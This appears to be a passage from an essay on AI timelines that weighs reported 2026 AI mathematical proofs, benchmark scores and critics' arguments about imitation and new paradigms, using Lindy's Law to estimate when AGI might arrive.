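Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would make the error as small as possible. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that none has a real part above 7/8. For *X* = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the October result would limit the error to about 10^14, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in the October proof, but his description suggests that it combined them in a new way. He told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together.

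On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. It descends from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who had settled a counterpart of the hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that is zero many times over at each of the points to be counted. A function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has *m* repeats at each of *N* points, then

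*N* ≤ *d* / *m*

so more repeats give a tighter limit on the number of points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the function, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same way.

In his note on the proof, Alpöge writes that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the setting in which to apply them. This led him and Claude to chains of "theta lifts", operations from an advanced part of number theory, in which each link partly substitutes for a repeated zero. Claude proposed that the chain should have about √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*. Alpöge calls this one of tens of steps that left him in awe, and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

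This proof may contain new concepts. Keating's first impression was that its ideas were "completely different". But mathematicians have to understand an idea before they can use it, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". He expects others to simplify the argument enormously. One team has already cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026).

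Specialists have checked this result more thoroughly than any of the others. A Lean check guarantees only that the code proves the statement written in it, so somebody also has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that develop Lean and its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Separate proof-checking programs also verified the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize.

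No program can check who had the ideas. The account of what Claude contributed comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes it, and he gave it in the week that the company's shares began trading. But he is also giving away credit for the most famous result of his career, which makes him more believable. He says that he steered the work and that AI supplied much of the invention.

These results weaken premise 3 for mathematics. AI has solved problems that had defeated experts for decades, which is well above the ordinary human level, and it has done so mainly with new answers and new combinations. If this work does not require the ability to form new concepts, that counts against premise 3. If it does, then AI has some of that ability, which counts against premise 2.

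### Biology and machine-learning research

Claims outside mathematics are harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported the response of a research group in Copenhagen, which said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings influenced the model's answer, the discovery was partly the group's. Testing whether an enzyme works would not show where the idea came from.

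Kirgis and colleagues tried a more controlled approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave AI agents questions from unpublished machine-learning research, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models.

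The mathematical results may transfer badly to medicine and materials science. In mathematics, a model can propose thousands of flawed proofs as long as a program such as Lean rejects them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that medicine and materials science have no comparable tool. Experiments can rule out some wrong proposals in those fields, but they take time and money.

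### ARC-AGI-3 and learning from little data

Premise 3 also includes the ability to learn from little data. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests something close to this. It places an AI system in small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI score at launch was below 1%.

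In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that is the same whichever company made the model, so it is the right figure for comparing models. The harness for the 99.9% used OpenAI's own features to manage what the model keeps in view during the game.

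The higher score also matters, because forecasts of human-level AI are about complete systems, and a developer can include such software in a product. The gap between the scores suggests that many of Astra's failures with the standard harness came from losing track of what had already happened, though the scores alone can't establish that. A critic can reply that discovering the rules of a small game is much easier than forming a new scientific concept, and that developers had six months to prepare their models for this kind of test.

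A model that adapts quickly to a new game may still have needed an enormous amount of training data. A person who hears and reads 10 million words a year would take in 200 million by the age of 20. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed about 11 trillion words, roughly 56,000 times as many. TsviBT's test is to match such a model with 300 times less data, which would still be nearly 200 times as many words as the person had. People also learn from sight, touch and movement, so a count of words exaggerates their advantage. But none of the mathematical results narrows this gap, because the models that produced them were already trained.

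Whether the gap matters for a forecast depends on the kind of work. Mathematics has a large literature and an unlimited supply of practice problems that programs can check. An engineer who joins a company with an unusual product has only a few hundred pages of documents and some colleagues to ask. A system that needs millions of examples to learn that job can't replace the engineer, even if it can prove many theorems. If a system can learn the job from the documents alone, as Astra learned the rules of the games, its inefficient training mainly costs the developer money.

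### Angular momentum and general relativity

Another way to test whether AI can form new concepts is to hide a known concept from it and see whether it arrives at that concept itself. TsviBT's abandoned angular momentum test took this approach, and the difficulty was deciding which related ideas to remove as well.

Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that largely avoids this difficulty. A developer would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. The model couldn't have copied a theory that nobody had written down yet. The developer would still have to exclude later editions, introductions and notes, because a single modern footnote could reveal the answer.

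Failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models train on. A model might fail for lack of data even if the same design could form new concepts with more. The test therefore measures originality and data efficiency together, though a critic who considers them the same ability, as TsviBT tends to, would not object to this.

A success could also be disputed. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and mathematicians from Riemann onward had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A skeptic could call general relativity a new combination of the two and deny that the machine had formed a new concept. Most physicists would find that absurd. But if a combination of existing ideas can be as original as general relativity, the finding that AI only combines existing methods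 is a weaker criticism than it sounds.

### Which of the critics' tests AI has met

The table covers tests and predictions that people stated before the results of 2026.

| Test or prediction | Proposed by | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM is the main contributor to a correct, somewhat novel mathematics or physics paper | Wyeth | Yes |
| No LLM produces a widely adopted new concept by summer 2026 | Pace, with TsviBT's rough agreement | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
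| AI comes up with many interesting mathematical concepts on its own | TsviBT | Not yet clear |
| AI matches earlier LLMs with 300 times less data | TsviBT | No evidence yet |
| AI solves mathematics | Ruthenis | No, but it is much closer |
| AI derives general relativity from knowledge up to 1911 | Hassabis | No evidence yet |

AI has clearly met only one of the critics' tests, Wyeth's. The unit distance result is enough to meet it, because the model found the counterexample and mathematicians understood it well enough to improve it. AI has not clearly met any of the tests that require new concepts or efficient learning, which also take longer to settle. A computer certified the Riemann proof in a day, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether its ideas are useful elsewhere. The lack of a widely adopted concept from AI by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI can't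 produce one.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that proving a result and understanding it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians had wanted a proof largely because they hoped it would explain why the hypothesis is true. If AI keeps producing proofs that people can't learn from, it will do the part of a mathematician's job that a program can check but leave much of the rest undone.

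Mathematics includes work that no program can check, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects this to remain a role for people as proofs begin to arrive faster than anyone can review them. People chose the problems in nearly all of the cases above. Erdős posed the unit distance question, the Clay Institute selected Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI compiled its 4,000 problems. If AI begins to pose questions that mathematicians drop their own work to pursue, that will be better evidence of its judgment than another solved problem, because it cannot find such questions by submitting guesses to a checker.

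## Whether imitation would mean a later date

The first three premises of the imitation objection are that today's systems get their abilities by reproducing human work, that they lack the ability people used to produce that work, and that human-level AI needs this ability. If all three are true, the date depends on premise 4, that nothing developers are now building will soon supply the missing ability. Critics who accept all four premises still disagree by decades. Ruthenis gives 2030 to 2040, while TsviBT's median is about 2075.

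### How long until the next big idea

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) addresses people who say that LLMs can never become AGI and that AGI needs a "new paradigm", so it is too far off to worry about. A new paradigm here means a way of building AI as different from LLMs as LLMs were from what came before. Alexander grants that AGI may need one, but disputes that this would make it too far off to worry about.

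He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017. Nine years have passed without an equally large advance, so the median wait for the next one is another nine years. More generally, if the last advance of the relevant size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

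*t* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last advance and the next. For the transformer, it gives a 25% chance (3/12) of the next advance within three years and a 50% chance (9/18) within nine. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI mostly expect it to take about three to five years. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore still take the late 2020s and early 2030s seriously.

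The same formula also allows for very long waits. The probability reaches 75% only after 27 years and 90% only after 81 years, so there is a one-in-four chance that the next such advance comes after 2053.

The result depends mostly on which past advance the missing advance resembles. The table applies the formula to each landmark on Alexander's list, although he uses only the transformer and deep learning.

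| Last advance of the relevant size | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within five years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 71% | 2028 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 56% | 2030 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 36% | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 24% | 2042 |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 8% | 2085 |
| Neural networks (1950s) | About 70 years | 7% | About 2096 |

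Alexander leaves out the oldest landmarks because he thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and will probably use deep learning. By his account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without LLMs, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else, so neither view requires starting again from the 1950s.

TsviBT rejects this way of measuring the distance. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, he compares "AGI will use deep learning" to "AGI will be a computer program". Both may be true, but they leave almost all of the design undecided. He also thinks nobody has good evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas AGI needs. In a comment on the debate, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 0.5–1%, well below even the 7% in the last row.

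Neither writer claims to know when the missing ideas will come. TsviBT concludes from this that the probability should be spread thinly over many decades. Under Lindy's Law, it is also spread over many decades, but much more of it falls in the next few years if the missing advance is about as large as the transformer. Arguing for a very late date therefore also requires showing that the missing advance is larger than the transformer.

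The formula can also be badly wrong in a particular case. Someone who used it in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, would have expected the next landmark by 1985, but on Alexander's list it came in 2010. This one case doesn't refute the formula, which gave a 21% chance of a wait that long.

Alexander expects the next wait to be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast and AI will increasingly help them. But he argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while larger LLMs keep getting better. If so, most of the new researchers are improving LLMs, and the search for a successor has grown less than the number of researchers. He thinks that if LLMs stop improving, the companies will need only a few months to try proposals they already have. A few months would be enough only if one of those proposals works,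 which the critics doubt.

### From the idea to a working system

Lindy's Law gives a date for the discovery of a new paradigm, which people would then have to turn into a working system. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years. Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

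His own list gives a reason for doubt, because it includes training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, so developers spent part of those five years without an idea they needed. A new design might also run badly on today's chips, or require a kind of data that nobody has collected. If developers need two years to turn the idea into human-level AI, the chance of reaching it within five years falls from 36% to 25%, because the idea has to arrive within three. If they need five years, they can meet that date only if someone has already had the idea.

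Byrnes expects the next paradigm in 5 to 25 years, and guesses that the new kind of AI will then go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, perhaps within a single training run. LLMs became useful quickly by imitating people, but he thinks existing human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding, much as AlphaZero learned board games from scratch. Most of the difficulty would come before the system was useful, and a method that got it to human level would take it further with little extra research.

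A commenter on Byrnes's post expects a slower transition that starts earlier. Researchers would probably have an inefficient version of the new method first, and could compensate by running it on the huge clusters built for LLMs. They might also combine it with LLMs, or train it partly by imitation. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The commenter also questions the comparison with AlphaZero, and estimates that a system of that kind needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human level to strongly superhuman level.

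### Combining the two possibilities

Most forecasters are unsure whether current methods are enough, so they have to combine two cases. Suppose, with an invented number, that human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving within five years if current methods suffice. If they don't, use the 36% from the transformer and ignore any delay after the discovery. When *p* is the chance that current methods suffice, the total is

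0.70 × *p* + 0.36 × (1 − *p*)

Giving current methods a 50% chance produces a forecast of 53%. A critic who gives them only a 10% chance gets 39%, so accepting most of the imitation objection lowers the forecast by just 14 percentage points.

This small difference depends on the 36% figure. If the missing advance is as fundamental as neural networks themselves, that figure drops to 7% and the totals become 38% and 13%, so the critic's doubts about LLMs make a large difference. A two-year delay after the discovery has a smaller effect, lowering the critic's 39% to about 30%.

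The 39% also assumes that one new paradigm is enough. Suppose instead that AGI needs two, that separate groups are looking for them at the same time, and that success in one search doesn't affect the other. The chance of finding both within five years is then

0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.13

and the critic's total falls to about 19%. It would be lower still if nobody could start looking for one idea before finding the other, as TsviBT believes of some of the missing ideas. Lindy's Law is no help in that case. On the day of the earlier discovery *a* is zero, and the formula makes the next one certain to follow at once.

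### Imitators as AI researchers

AI that only imitates might still bring human-level AI sooner by helping people find what it lacks. Demski defends this possibility in the debate with TsviBT, although he accepts much of the criticism of LLMs. He found that LLMs could explain category theory as well as a textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way.

He thinks that combining existing knowledge could still take AI a long way. He calls the limit the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. AI research may have an unusual amount to gain because it has many ideas that nobody has tested properly. A professor's plan for an artificial mind might take generations of graduate students thirty years to program. If AI could do the programming in a few weeks, researchers could try the whole backlog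 and combine the ideas that worked. The AI wouldn't need original ideas, since people would still direct the research.

TsviBT agrees that AI can speed up the research that leads to AGI, but doubts that it will do so by much more than a factor of two. He thinks the ideas this research needs come from long struggle with a problem, and that most researchers never have such an idea, however much time they save on programming. He also thinks AI companies are mostly working on something other than this research, so doing their work three times as fast would not bring AGI closer. He gives that work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030.

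How much a twofold speed-up matters depends on the size of the gap. If research goes *s* times as fast from now on, the formula becomes

*s* · *t* / (*a* + *s* · *t*)

Doubling the speed raises the chance of an advance like the transformer within five years from 36% to 53%, and of one like the invention of neural networks from 7% to 13%. Someone who accepts the speed-up can therefore still expect a long wait only if they think the gap is as large as TsviBT does.

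The mathematical results of 2026 favour Demski's view. AI found solutions that specialists had missed for decades, largely by combining known methods. In 2025 Demski described a world two years ahead in which AI could handle most programming and much of mathematics without much creativity. In mathematics, at least, AI has already reached roughly that point. But he gave only a 30% chance that people with such tools would create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years, and nothing has yet tested whether they would. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is less relevant and doesn't settle whether imitation would mean a later date, because TsviBT explicitly set aside how fast companies can do what they are already doing.

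Whether imitation would mean a later date depends partly on how much conceptual novelty AI research needs. Demski thinks design has mattered less than effort and computing power, and says that transformers and the recurrent networks they replaced do about equally well when researchers put similar resources into them. Byrnes points to a 2020 study in which the two kinds of network improved along different curves as computing power increased, which is evidence that design matters. However, Demski counts two large changes in training since 2022, human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and both applied an existing method to LLMs. If the missing advance is also a new use of an existing method, a system that is good at combining methods could find it.

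Demski nevertheless took the objection seriously enough to lower his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 50–60% to about 30% during the debate. He noticed that changes in training on that scale had come about once every two years, so only one or two more were likely before AI would have to be doing much of the research itself. He also expected that investors could not keep paying for ever larger training runs beyond about 2028 to 2030, and he gave scaling alone no more than a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by 2030. TsviBT still saw no justification for 30%. He would want to see a project's core parts already working before predicting that it will finish within a few years.

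A commenter on the debate thought TsviBT had neglected the strongest argument for his side, that LLMs were bad at getting things done. Claude had run a small vending business worse than a high-school student would have, and the commenter suspected serious research needs the same skills. The commenter promised to reconsider if AI's time horizon on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview seems to meet that condition. But Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, which suggests the condition may not have been met, even allowing for the stricter success rate.

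Byrnes doubts that LLMs will discover the next paradigm. He expects them to help researchers as Google and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, already do. This comparison looks weaker now that an OpenAI model has found the counterexample in Erdős's unit distance problem, which neither Google nor PyTorch could have done.

Researchers can test a new learning algorithm by running it and seeing what it learns, although no program can certify it as Lean certifies a proof. Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI could train on a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, each test would need little compute and AI agents could try a very large number of designs, which would make it more likely that LLMs will find their own successor.

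### Doubting scaling while expecting AI sooner

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The poll is often quoted as evidence that researchers think AGI is far away, but in the AI Impacts surveys the median date for HLMI had moved from 2061 to 2042.

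The two results are compatible because the AAAI question was about a method and had no date in it. Consider a researcher at the end of 2024 who was certain that scaling would fail and that human-level AI needed one more advance as large as the transformer, which was then seven years old. Lindy's Law gives that advance a chance by 2042 of

18 / (7 + 18) = 72%

For an advance as large as deep learning, the figure is 56%. So a researcher who completely rejected scaling could still have given a date before 2042, unless they expected a long delay after the discovery or thought several advances were missing. Researchers who doubted scaling in both 2016 and 2024 could also have moved their dates earlier if they thought less was missing by 2024.

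The panel behind the report named some missing abilities, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists as long-term planning, continuous learning and a structured memory for past events. These are serious gaps, but the list includes no estimate of how long it will take to close them. The report's chapter on robots and other physical agents is fairly hopeful. It suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the components for human-level performance, and it identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far.

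Many respondents may also have had a combination of existing methods in mind. Among those who answered AAAI's questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. Researchers have had such techniques since the 1950s, and LLMs can already use some of them as tools. Someone who expects progress from combining these techniques with LLMs can reject the view that scaling alone is enough without believing that progress must wait for an undiscovered idea.

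The poll's sample and timing also affect how to interpret the 76%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a fifth were students, so the poll reached relatively few people from the companies that build the leading models. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on physical agents, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was just beginning. A respondent who said that more data and computing power would not be enough could reasonably see the gains from that training as confirmation.

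Some objections to scaling aren't about dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, told New Scientist that investing so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results "always seemed to me to be misplaced". He could hold that view whether he expected AGI in 2030 or in 2100. To learn about dates from such a poll, AAAI would also have had to ask respondents how many advances they thought were missing and how large those advances were.
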